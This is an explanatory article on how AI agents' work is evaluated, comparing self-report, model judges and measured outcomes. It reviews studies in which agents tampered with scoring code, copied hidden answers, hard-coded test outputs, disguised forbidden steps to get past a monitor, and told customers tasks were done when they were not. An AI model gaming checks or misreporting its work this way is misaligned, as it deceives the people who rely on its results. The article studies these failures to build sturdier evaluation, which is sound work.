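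As a remedy, the evaluator could write its own list before reading the executor's. The overlap would also indicate how many criteria both had missed, by the same capture-recapture method that the buyer used for her suppliers. Suppose the executor lists 27 criteria, the evaluator lists 20, and 18 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 27 × 20 / 18 = 30, and the two lists contain 29 different criteria, so about one is missing. If both agents run on the same model, they will probably omit the same criteria, so the true number missing will be higher than the estimate.

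In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked when agents benefit from telling an evaluator about a new way to measure their work. The agents are workers and firms, not AI systems. A client offers a price for a job. Only the agent knows what the job will cost, and it accepts if the price covers that cost. The agent also knows of a measurable feature that is correlated with the cost, such as the distance of a taxi ride, but the client doesn't know this feature exists. Before the client sets a price, the agent decides whether to reveal the feature. If it does, the client can verify the feature for every job, so the agent cannot lie about it.

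Suppose that costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and that each finished job is worth $150 to the client. If the client knows nothing about individual jobs and offers a price p, the agent accepts a share p/100 of the jobs, and the client gains 150 − p on each job accepted. The client's average gain, p(150 − p)/100, is highest when the price is $75. The table compares this with two features that the agent could reveal. The averages cover all jobs, including those the agent turns down.

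| What the client can see | Best price to offer | Agent's average gain | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual jobs | $75 | $28.13 | $56.25 |
| Which jobs cost more than $80 | $100 for those, $75 for the rest | $30.13 | $66.25 |
| Which jobs cost less than $25 | $25 for those, $87.50 for the rest | $22.66 | $70.31 |

The agent gains by revealing which jobs are expensive, because it can then afford to accept them. It will conceal the feature that marks cheap jobs, even though that feature is worth more to the client, because the client would stop overpaying for those jobs. Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a broad class of cost distributions, as long as the job's value to the client is neither too low nor too high. They also show that an agent sometimes does best by revealing a feature with random errors added. This leaves both sides better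 off in some cases where the agent would otherwise reveal nothing.

Unlike the agent in the model, an AI executor does not earn a fee for each job, and it can misreport what it measures. The model covers the cost of the work, not its quality, so it cannot be used to predict what a language model will put in a contract. But it does suggest that an executor that benefits from approval has a reason to propose criteria that show how hard the task was and to leave out those that would reveal an easy route. In the model, the client never loses by learning about another measure. This supports letting the executor add criteria, as long as it cannot remove any and others propose criteria too.

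### Graders on agent platforms

Developers no longer have to build their own evaluator. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a grader that a developer can attach to an agent on the company's platform. The developer has to supply a rubric. After each attempt, the grader scores each criterion individually, using a context window separate from the agent's, and the agent receives an explanation of what failed. The agent gets three rounds by default, and the developer can allow up to 20. If the agent runs out of rounds, the platform reports that the run hit its limit and does not count the work as satisfactory. It reports a different result if the rubric does not fit the task, for example because the two contradict each other.

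According to *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), this grader uses the same model and tools as the agent that wrote the work but cannot see that agent's reasoning. It can open the finished files and look things up itself. The design therefore separates everything in the table above except the model, provided that the developer's rubric is final and does not come from the executor.

In one example, an agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The rubric covers seven topics, and for every source the grader has to open the link, find the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim. The first draft failed on two topics. It described the electricity supplier's demand charges without giving a figure, and took a charging company's losses from a news article, although the rubric required the company's official annual or quarterly report. The second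 draft cited a document from the US financial regulator's website, but the grader recognised it as a press release the company had filed there. The third draft passed, and the whole process took 13 minutes.

Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader will approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can pass a brief with any paragraph on the subject, without opening a source. It has to do more if the rubric requires a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. But even with a detailed rubric and access to the evidence, a grader may still not check every condition. The detailed rubric required figures from the company's most recent report, but the brief approved in the May 2026 run gave the loss for 2024. A listed company would have published several reports since then.

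Anthropic reports in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) that the feature raised task success by up to ten percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The ten-point figure comes from the company's own tests and is the best result, not the average. The agent with the grader also had detailed criteria and specific feedback, so the gain does not measure the effect of a separate context alone.

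The goal command in Claude Code makes nearly the opposite choice. Its evaluator is usually a different model from the working agent, by default Anthropic's small Haiku according to Inventive HQ, but it sees only the conversation. The evaluator keeps the working agent from finishing early, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also advises users to set a limit, such as five tries. A user who wants evidence from outside the conversation can instead install what Anthropic calls a Stop hook, which can run the user's own script. The script gives the same verdict every time on the same files, but it can check only what the user was able to express as a program.

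OpenAI similarly advises users setting a goal for its coding agent, Codex, to name one objective and one stopping condition, say what the agent must not change, and specify the commands or files that will prove progress. The user, rather than the agent, then writes the criteria. The executor may still be able to mislead whoever reads the proof, depending on who runs the commands.

### Research agents with an independent scorer

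Anthropic has also used separate evaluation for AI agents that do research. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce each of ten problems in the behaviour of small open models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

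Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent first wrote a short paper describing it and explaining why it should work. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the score. A monitoring model read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and submitted it to a separate evaluator, which ran the tests and returned only overall scores. The agents knew the names of most tests but never saw the questions, and they were not told which additional test the researchers had held back.

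For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.577 to 0.800 would have closed 53 per cent of the gap. The evaluator combined the results of three to five tests per problem by taking their geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. This penalises uneven results: closing 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap gives an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent, and a method that yields no improvement on one test scores zero overall.

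The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem, according to Anthropic's summary. The top-scoring method for each problem also beat the untrained model on the test the researchers kept back. That result is much better evidence than a rising score on the tests the agents were trying to do well on.

The comparison with people is less clear. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' average counts only the best of many attempts in each run, while the researchers' proposals were single attempts that they could not revise after seeing a score. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues note that picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result,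 and they do not treat the two averages as directly comparable.

Another experiment shows that an independent evaluator achieves little if its criteria are too narrow. Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same weakness, it closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9 per cent on the other. They repeated this with three teams working on harmful requests, each scored on a different test, and the improvements again failed to carry over. The evaluator was independent and its scores were correct, but the agents had found ways to do well on one test without fixing the underlying problem.

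The evaluator's pass mark for general ability was also loose. It rejected a method only if the model's score fell by more than the margin of error, which on an instruction-following test meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but the score on that test fell with all ten, and with five of them it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often because some comparisons share a starting score. The methods therefore probably did some harm, which the evaluator measured but was not set up to reject.

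Scores also became less informative near the top of the ranking. For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking and tested the resulting models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. For models trained to resist hidden instructions, one of the worst methods scored 7.8 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a middling one scored 2.5, and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the middling method. With four methods per problem, this is suggestive at most, but it is what one would expect if the agents' later gains came partly from fitting the tests.

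Chen and colleagues also searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. This requires no access to the evaluator, because even a sound measurement varies randomly. One such attempt reached the top three for its problem. In other cases, agents built training data that imitated a test, or they described a forbidden step in harmless terms to get it past the monitor. None of those attempts reached the top three.

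The monitors that looked for cheating had a separate context from the agents but ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, in which the agents often stated openly what they were doing. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

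## Is a second model reading the work enough, or must the evaluator measure results itself?

An *in-band* evaluator sees only what the executor produced, while an *out-of-band* evaluator measures results through a channel the executor cannot write to. The small model behind Claude Code's goal command is in-band because it reads only the conversation. A shop that counts its orders after an agent rewrites its website is evaluating the agent out-of-band. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws a related distinction between a passive judge, which relies on the material it receives, and an active one, which plans its own checks and gathers evidence with tools. An active judge can still be in-band if every file it opens came from the executor.

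In-band evaluators are cheaper and much easier to set up, so it would be useful to know whether a good enough one makes measurement unnecessary. Park and Choi became interested in this question because of a live web service whose agent worked in a loop for six weeks and judged its own progress. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated because each had produced some new analysis, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or did not grow. The agent noticed the stagnation, but the loop could count that observation as a new analysis too. Once acceptance depended on outside results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. A single case can't show what caused the switch, so Park and Choi built an experiment.

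### One signup page, three evaluators

The agent had to edit a small website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the marketing text and the steps a visitor goes through. The visitors were simulated. After each change, a simulator read four properties of the site: whether it had a clear call to action (such as a "Sign up" button), the size of the page, the number of steps, and the length of the text. It combined them into a weighted sum s and turned this into a probability of signing up:

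p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The simulator then counted the signups among a fixed group of visitors, using the same random numbers in every round of a run. In effect, each visitor had a fixed threshold between 0 and 1 and signed up if p was above it. Raising p could therefore never lower the count, and a rise or fall in signups was never due to luck.

Each run had six rounds. In each round the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, while a rejection returned the site to its last accepted version. Park and Choi kept the agent's model, tools and number of rounds the same and compared three evaluators, with three runs each:

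| Evaluator | What it uses | When it accepts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent's own account | The agent edited the files and gave a reason |
| Strong reader | The agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts | It judges the change to be an improvement |
| Measured count | The simulated signups | Signups rose |

The strong reader was a more capable model than the agent. Its prompt instructed it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned that decorative additions can bloat a page and put visitors off. The reader never saw the number of signups. The simulator also measured every change in the self-report and strong-reader runs. These measurements didn't affect the verdicts, but Park and Choi could use them to check the verdicts afterwards.

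The comparison depends on the agent being unable to reach the simulator. Park and Choi therefore ran the two in separate containers (isolated software environments) on networks with no route between them. The agent had internet access because it needed to call its language model. The two shared only the folder holding the live site, which the simulator could read but not change.

They tested this barrier before every run. The simulator's container served a secret string, known as a canary. The host computer first fetched the string to confirm that the server was working, because a server that was switched off would also have passed the test. Then the agent's container tried to fetch the string using the exact network address, and tried to read the simulator's records from its own file system. The run started only if both attempts failed. In every round, a scan also searched the agent's output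 and files for the string and would have stopped the experiment if it had found it, but the string never appeared. These checks cover network and file access but not every possible way of influencing the result.

### What the evaluators let through

The site started with 33.3 signups on average. In all 54 rounds the agent claimed its change would raise signups, but in 30 of them (56 per cent) signups did not rise.

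| | Self-report | Strong reader | Measured count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that did not raise signups | 10 (56%) | 4 (44%) | 0 |
| Real improvements rejected | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 0 of 8 |
| Highest signups reached, on average | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final signups, on average | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

With each of the three evaluators, ten of the agent's 18 proposed changes failed to raise signups, but the evaluators differed in which changes they approved.

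Park and Choi tested whether a strong enough reader would bring the error rate within 0.05 of the measured count's. The strong reader's error rate was 0.44, far outside that margin. It accepted five of the eight changes that helped and four of the ten that did not. Picking nine of the 18 at random would do at least as well about 32 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the strong reader could tell good changes from bad ones, but with so few cases, it doesn't rule out a moderate ability to do so.

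Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web marketing. It accepted a redesigned top section with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23. It accepted a short mention of other customers above the signup button, and signups fell by 10. Because it suspected broken links, it rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups. The third improvement it rejected was removing email verification, and its concern about unverified signups was fair.

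One of the self-report runs shows how a site can get worse while every change looks like progress:

| Round | Change | Effect on signups | Live signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two early steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear headline and call to action | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added a mention of other customers | −6 | 98 |
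| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | −6 | 91 |

In its own record of this run, the agent claimed six improvements. Its claims were correct while it was fixing the original site's obvious faults, but then it went on applying standard marketing advice, which no longer helped. If its owner had compared only the start and the end, she would have seen signups almost triple and had no reason to suspect that the last three changes did harm.

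Some of these results follow from the rules of the experiment. Under the measured count, a change is accepted only if signups rise, so the error rate must be zero and the live count can never fall. Under self-report, whatever the agent recommends is accepted, so the error rate is the share of the agent's changes that failed. Running the experiment was necessary to learn how large that share was, and how often the strong reader would wrongly accept or wrongly reject a change.

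On average, the self-report runs ended 36 signups below the measured-count runs. About half of this gap arose because the self-report runs lost signups after their best round, which the rules of the measured-count runs prevent. The other half arose because their best rounds were lower, and with only three runs of each kind, that may be partly luck. The measured-count runs ended on 130, 117 and 92 signups, and the lowest is only one signup better than the run in the table.

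Measuring the results also gave the agent more information, because its feedback included the number of signups. To see whether this mattered, Park and Choi ran three more runs in which the agent learned only whether its change had been accepted. These ended on 122, 104 and 104, averaging 110.0. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping bad changes off the site, although three runs are too few to rule out some benefit from seeing the number of signups.

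### When the requirements can be read off the page

If the strong reader failed because it could not see the result, it should do well when the result is visible. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, which required the site to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator received these five requirements, and the score was the number met.

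The strong reader made no mistakes on this task, accepting every change that raised the score and rejecting the rest. Self-report still had an error rate of 0.50, because it accepts everything the agent recommends, even when anyone could check the claim. These errors were less serious than those on the signup task, since the useless changes were mostly harmless polishing after the site had met all five requirements.

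In an earlier version of the experiment, the strong reader's error rate on this task was 0.17. It had received shortened files, without the exact changes or its own earlier decisions. The errors disappeared when Park and Choi supplied the full files, the changes, and the decisions. This suggests that an in-band evaluator may need the complete record even on an easy task.

Park and Choi conclude that the deciding factor is whether the evidence of success lies inside or outside the material the evaluator reads. This needs some qualification, because in both tasks the files contained everything that determined the score. As Park and Choi acknowledge, the strong reader could have worked out the page size and text length for itself. It knew the rule on the second task, but on the signup task it lacked the formula that turned those properties into signups. A useful follow-up would repeat the signup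 task with a reader that also receives a list of earlier changes and their measured effects. If that reader judged well, developers could measure occasionally and let a model judge the rest. With real visitors nobody knows the formula, so someone would still have to measure at some point.

The size of the effects depends on the simulator, which ignores the quality of the text. In it, a customer's quotation can only make the page longer and heavier. If the simulator used different weights, some of the changes that did harm would have helped. Park and Choi therefore claim only that a gap between the evaluators exists, not how large it would be elsewhere. They also used only one agent model and one stronger model as the reader.

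Park and Choi wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds before measuring, but they did not freeze the preregistration document as planned, and they amended its definition of an error. The draft counted an accepted change as an error only if its effect was exactly zero, while the published definition also includes changes that reduced signups. On the signup task, every bad change that an evaluator accepted reduced signups, so all three evaluators would have had an error rate of zero under the original definition. The new definition makes more sense, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one. Park and Choi report results under both definitions, but their main finding depends on the new one.

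Real measurements are also noisy. Suppose two identical pages are shown to separate groups of visitors, and each page gets 100 signups on average. The difference between them will vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to about 14, which is larger than four of the six effects in the table above. A rule that accepts any rise would accept about half of all useless changes, so a real out-of-band evaluator needs many more visitors or a stricter threshold.

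### Predicting what real visitors will do

Companies often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and compare the results. These tests offer a way to check whether models also struggle to judge pages outside a simulation. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. The new version had won about three-quarters of them, so a judge that always chose the new version would have looked accurate without knowing anything. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

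κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.14. A more expensive model, tried on 159 of the tests, did no better. Fifteen people who had run A/B tests judged 50 cases and scored −0.03, although they agreed with one another fairly well (0.53).

Two different models also agreed with each other (kappa of 0.74) much more than with the real results (about 0.2). Dooskin calculates that 16 votes from one model carried about as much information as two independent votes. The formula for combining several checks is unreliable here because it assumes that the checks fail independently.

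Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells simulated shoppers for testing websites. Most of these results are easier to believe because they are unfavourable to that kind of product. A later study from the same company is more favourable. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict whether the original page won, the new version won, or the result was inconclusive in 318 real tests. Always choosing the new version would have been right 43 per cent of the time. Three general-purpose models were right 51, 59 and 62 per cent of the time. Squoosh's own model, trained on records of how people browse websites, simulated 1,000 shoppers on each version and was right 84 per cent of the time.

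General-purpose models can therefore predict some of what visitors will do, and a model with the right training may predict much more. The 84 per cent is the company's figure for its own product on private data, and the company does not know how far the tested sites overlap with those in the training data. Its model also missed 19 of the 137 new versions that won. Pasula and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to decide which changes to test first, so the final decision would still depend on how real visitors respond.

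### Two studies that seem to disagree about model judges

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model reading an agent's code was very good at spotting cheating. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with some of the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, reading them from the test file or editing the tests. The judge model received the problem and the finished program and decided whether the program was a genuine attempt. It did this well enough that also running hidden tests added little.

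This evidence is weaker than it sounds. On the 145 problems with sound tests, only four of the 290 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code contained outright cheating. GPT-5 caught all four and raised one false alarm, but a judge that catches only half of all cheats would still catch four out of four one time in 16. People reviewed every submission that a model or another detector flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the study may have missed cheats that no detector flagged. On the nine problems with faulty tests, where what counts as cheating is often debatable, GPT-5 missed two cases.

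*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which agents handled requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program then checked the database to see whether the agent had carried out each request. Agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those cases (36 per cent) they told the customer that the job was done. For example, an agent might say that a refund had gone to the customer's card when the database contained no refund.

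Advani asked five models to spot these false successes, using five prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random real success, so guessing would score 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64. Three of the judges also received the complete task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and the best of them scored 0.63.

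The location of the evidence explains the result in EvilGenie. A program that contains the expected answers is itself the evidence of cheating, and contest programs are short enough to read in full. Park and Choi interpret it in this way, as a case like their second task. But location does not explain Advani's result, because most of the judges' prompts included the agent's tool calls and the replies from the tools. A refund that the agent never issued would be missing from that record, and a judge with the list of required actions could have looked for it. (Advani's classifiers, described below, received tool replies cut to 300 characters. If the judges' transcripts were shortened too, some of the evidence may have been missing.)

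Part of the explanation is that the judges believed what the agents told customers. They rated conversations that ended with a confident claim of success as much more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, whatever had happened. But when Advani removed the agent's closing message, the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. The kind of evidence probably matters too. In EvilGenie, a judge has to recognise something suspicious that is present, while in a customer-service conversation it often has to notice that a necessary step is missing or has a wrong detail. The amount of material may also matter. Gabor and colleagues point out that judges in another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, were much worse at spotting cheating in large software projects than in contest programs.

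Newer models may well do better than Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini. But Claude Opus 5, the best model in Meta's test of finding cheating in long logs, scored only 65 out of 100.

Advani reports that judges also failed on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but that comparison is a poor test of them. The judges had to decide whether agents had completed their tasks, and every agent in the sample had failed. Half of the agents had claimed success and the rest had admitted failure. A judge scored higher by rating the agents that claimed success as more likely to have failed. A perfect judge would rate all of them as failures and score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.54.

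The customer-service transcripts did contain signs of failure. Advani trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in them, using the database results to label which conversations had succeeded. One classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of conversations for review, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best model judge. Half of its flags were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7. Like a reader of signup pages that has seen past measurements, the classifier depends on outcomes someone has already measured, and it needs new measurements when the work changes.

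False success was also much rarer in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result during the conversation. There, 3 per cent of failures were false successes, compared with 45 per cent or more in the airline and retail tasks. Advani treats the idea that this check explains the difference as a hypothesis, because the telecom tasks differ in other ways and include only 15 false successes.

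### Letting the judge inspect the result

A model judge can also gather evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without tools for doing this, using 516 records of agents' work on web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the files, databases and documents, the benchmark replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then open and query. Access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gain was largest for presentations, which can be wrong in ways that the list of the agent's actions doesn't reveal. GPT-5-mini's score on these rose from 45 to 76.

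The judges still made many mistakes. Giving them more steps to investigate helped, but more reasoning did not consistently help. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, better than GPT-5-mini with them, so a strong model that only reads the work can match a weaker one that investigates. Shi and colleagues did not test the strongest models with tools.

When success depends on the state of a program, ordinary software can often check it more reliably than a model can. *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop applications, compared a model judge with programs that read the application's exact state. The model judge worked from the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, first selecting the steps most likely to contain evidence. Its verdict matched a human's on 95 of 120 tasks, while the programs' verdicts matched on 113. The two were much closer on individual criteria,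 where the model judge agreed with people 92.2 per cent of the time and the programs 97.3 per cent. The gap is wider for whole tasks because each has several criteria, and a mistake on one can change the verdict.

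## How is the evaluator kept out of the executor's reach?

A program that reads an application's exact state is a reliable evaluator only if the executor cannot change the program. Some agents work in a folder that also contains the scoring code and sometimes the answers. Such an agent can rewrite the scorer or copy the answers, even if its developers consider the scorer a separate evaluator. Park and Choi prevented this in their signup experiment by putting the simulator on a network the agent could not reach, but many set-ups are far less strict.

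### Locking the scorer and hiding the answers

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two protections separately and together. Their agents tried to improve three small machine-learning projects, which predicted credit risk, classified photographs, and labelled sentences as positive or negative. The agents could edit every file in their folders, including the program that computed the score. They could cheat by tampering with that program or by *leakage* (letting the training program read data reserved for the final test).

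To detect tampering, Atinafu and Cohen compared two scores for each run. The reported score came from the evaluation program in the agent's folder, including any edits the agent had made. The trusted score came from reference code, and in the locked conditions the system ran a clean copy of it from outside the folder. They also checked whether the evaluation program had changed and logged which files the training program opened. A difference between the two scores did not by itself count as cheating, because it also occurred in 11 of 240 unprotected control runs in which the agent changed nothing.

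They ran a scripted attack that tried both kinds of cheating, and ordinary agents whose instructions were only to improve the score:

| Protection | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The score comes from the outside copy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The training program cannot open test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
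| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results mostly confirm that each protection prevents only the problem it was designed for. Locking the evaluator makes tampering pointless, because the score no longer comes from the file the agent edits, but a model that has learned the test answers still gets an excellent score.

The ordinary runs are more informative. Agents tampered in half of them and never tried to read the test data. The two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old, and a weak model asked to raise a score may edit the evaluation program out of confusion. Each model also ran equally often in two agent set-ups, so a rate of exactly one half could mean agents in one set-up always tampered and agents in the other never did. Still, the reported scores would have misled anyone who relied on them, because they were often well above the trusted ones.

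More capable agents do look for the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed contracts in folders that still contained results from earlier tests. The agents found the expected answers in these files and repeated them, scoring 47 out of 47. In a clean environment without file tools, the score was 32 out of 47. Losing the tools may also have made the contract review itself harder, so cheating may not explain all 15 extra passes.

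In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, locking the evaluator raised the median running time of ordinary agents by about 25 to 31 per cent, which they attribute to extra rounds of evaluation and trusted checks. Blocking access to the test data added only a few per cent, and both protections together added about 2 per cent in the control runs. The blocking works inside the training process and could miss a file that a separate process opens, so they suggest enforcing it through the operating system instead.

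### How exposed are well-known benchmarks?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. BenchJack first maps the points where the evaluator handles something the executor controls. It then searches for eight known kinds of flaw and builds a submission to score as high as possible without doing the tasks. BenchJack must use the official scoring procedure and only actions open to an ordinary agent. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task, and it found 219 flaws in all.

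A major flaw in four benchmarks was that the executor and evaluator shared an environment. In four benchmarks, including two of those, the evaluator relied on output that the executor could alter. Two benchmarks left the correct answers where the executor could access them, and two unsafely ran or interpreted material from the executor.

SWE-bench Verified shows why protecting only part of the evaluator can fail. Its scoring system undoes edits to the test files, but Wang and colleagues found that it restores only the files on its list. The tests then run in an environment that the submission has already changed, so the submission can alter the reported results. Running the evaluation in a separate environment would make it unnecessary to list everything that might affect it.

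These findings show what a determined attacker could do, but ordinary agents exploit such weaknesses much less often. Nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified was exploitable, yet CAISI found very few successful cheats in its logs of that benchmark. Still, the risk is real, and Wang and colleagues cite the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers announced a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers were copies of the official fixes, which it had found in the projects' version histories.

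Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which already had fairly good isolation. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks on these four were exploitable. On two of those benchmarks BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks, though another auditor might. Where the agent and the evaluator ran in the same process, repairs to the code were easy to get round, and the benchmark needed redesigning.

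### Tests the executor never sees

An agent that knows what a locked evaluator tests can still fit its work to those tests. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* therefore advises users of AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly rewriting and scoring them, to do more than lock the evaluator. It recommends putting the scoring code in a file the model cannot see, checking that protected code has not changed, and testing the winning program on held-out data.

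*SpecBench* measures how much difference held-out tests make. Agents build 30 pieces of software from written specifications, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. They can run the visible tests as often as they like, and each of these checks one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test does all three in a single query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification passes both sets. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

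gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all agents scored close to 100 per cent on the visible tests, while their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Its features worked separately but did not share the information needed for queries that combined them.

The gap grows with the size of the task, which *SpecBench* measures by the number of lines in a reference solution. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap is 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it doesn't predict the gap well for any particular project. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

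*SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. A program can do worse on the hidden tests simply because they are harder. Suppose 95 per cent of a program's features work and the faults are independent. It would pass 95 per cent of the single-feature tests but only 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, of tests that combine four features, a gap of 14 points without any gaming. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. A hidden set of single-feature tests would help separate gaming from lack of skill.

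Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows how a search for high scores can reward them. An agent asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run, wrote a real one that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a version that stored the correct outputs for the visible tests and looked them up. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search compared only visible scores, so it kept this version.

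Showing agents more of the combined tests cut the gap on one database task from 35 to 9 points, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler. Hidden tests also reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Claude Opus 4.6, working under human supervision, built a compiler that passed a public suite of more than 900 programs. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, a fault the public suite had never checked for.

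Hiding tests also has a drawback, because agents use them to find their own mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for software tasks so that they contradicted the written task, told agents to follow the written task, and counted every pass as cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of one set of these impossible tasks. Hiding the tests brought such passes close to zero, partly because a program can hardly match a wrong answer that the agent has never seen. But agents also solved fewer of the original, fair tasks when the tests were hidden.

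Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it could not stop a program from recognising a test and treating it differently. Letting agents stop and report a faulty task was simpler and also helped some models. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These models are all from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the trade-off between feedback and secrecy does not depend on the model.

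### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

Developers still use model judges for questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether a new instruction is sensible or merely memorises a test case. Wahi's design limits how much depends on such a judge. The system improves the written instructions of agents that review contracts and check legal compliance. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the instructions, and a judge grades the draft. None of the three has tools, so a coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the changes.

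Each draft first goes through fixed checks in ordinary code. These limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the agent's output will keep its required format. The judge receives only drafts that pass and cannot reverse a rejection. If the judge approves a draft, the coordinator applies the change, reruns the tests, and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

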